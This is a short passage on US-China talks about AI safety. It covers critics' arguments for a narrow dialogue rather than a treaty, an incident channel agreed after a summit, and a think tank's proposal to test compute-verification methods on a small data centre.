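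Some critics accept talks but not a treaty. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue backed by strict export controls. After the September summit, he said its modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Korea Times article also argues against a broad deal, but says each side should see what the other fears and how it is addressing those fears. It notes that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year.

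IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures before either government decides whether it wants a limit. This would cost little and bind no one. Engineers from both countries could test a network tap or a method of counting chips on a small, unimportant data centre, where a failure would reveal no secrets and a false alarm would do no harm.
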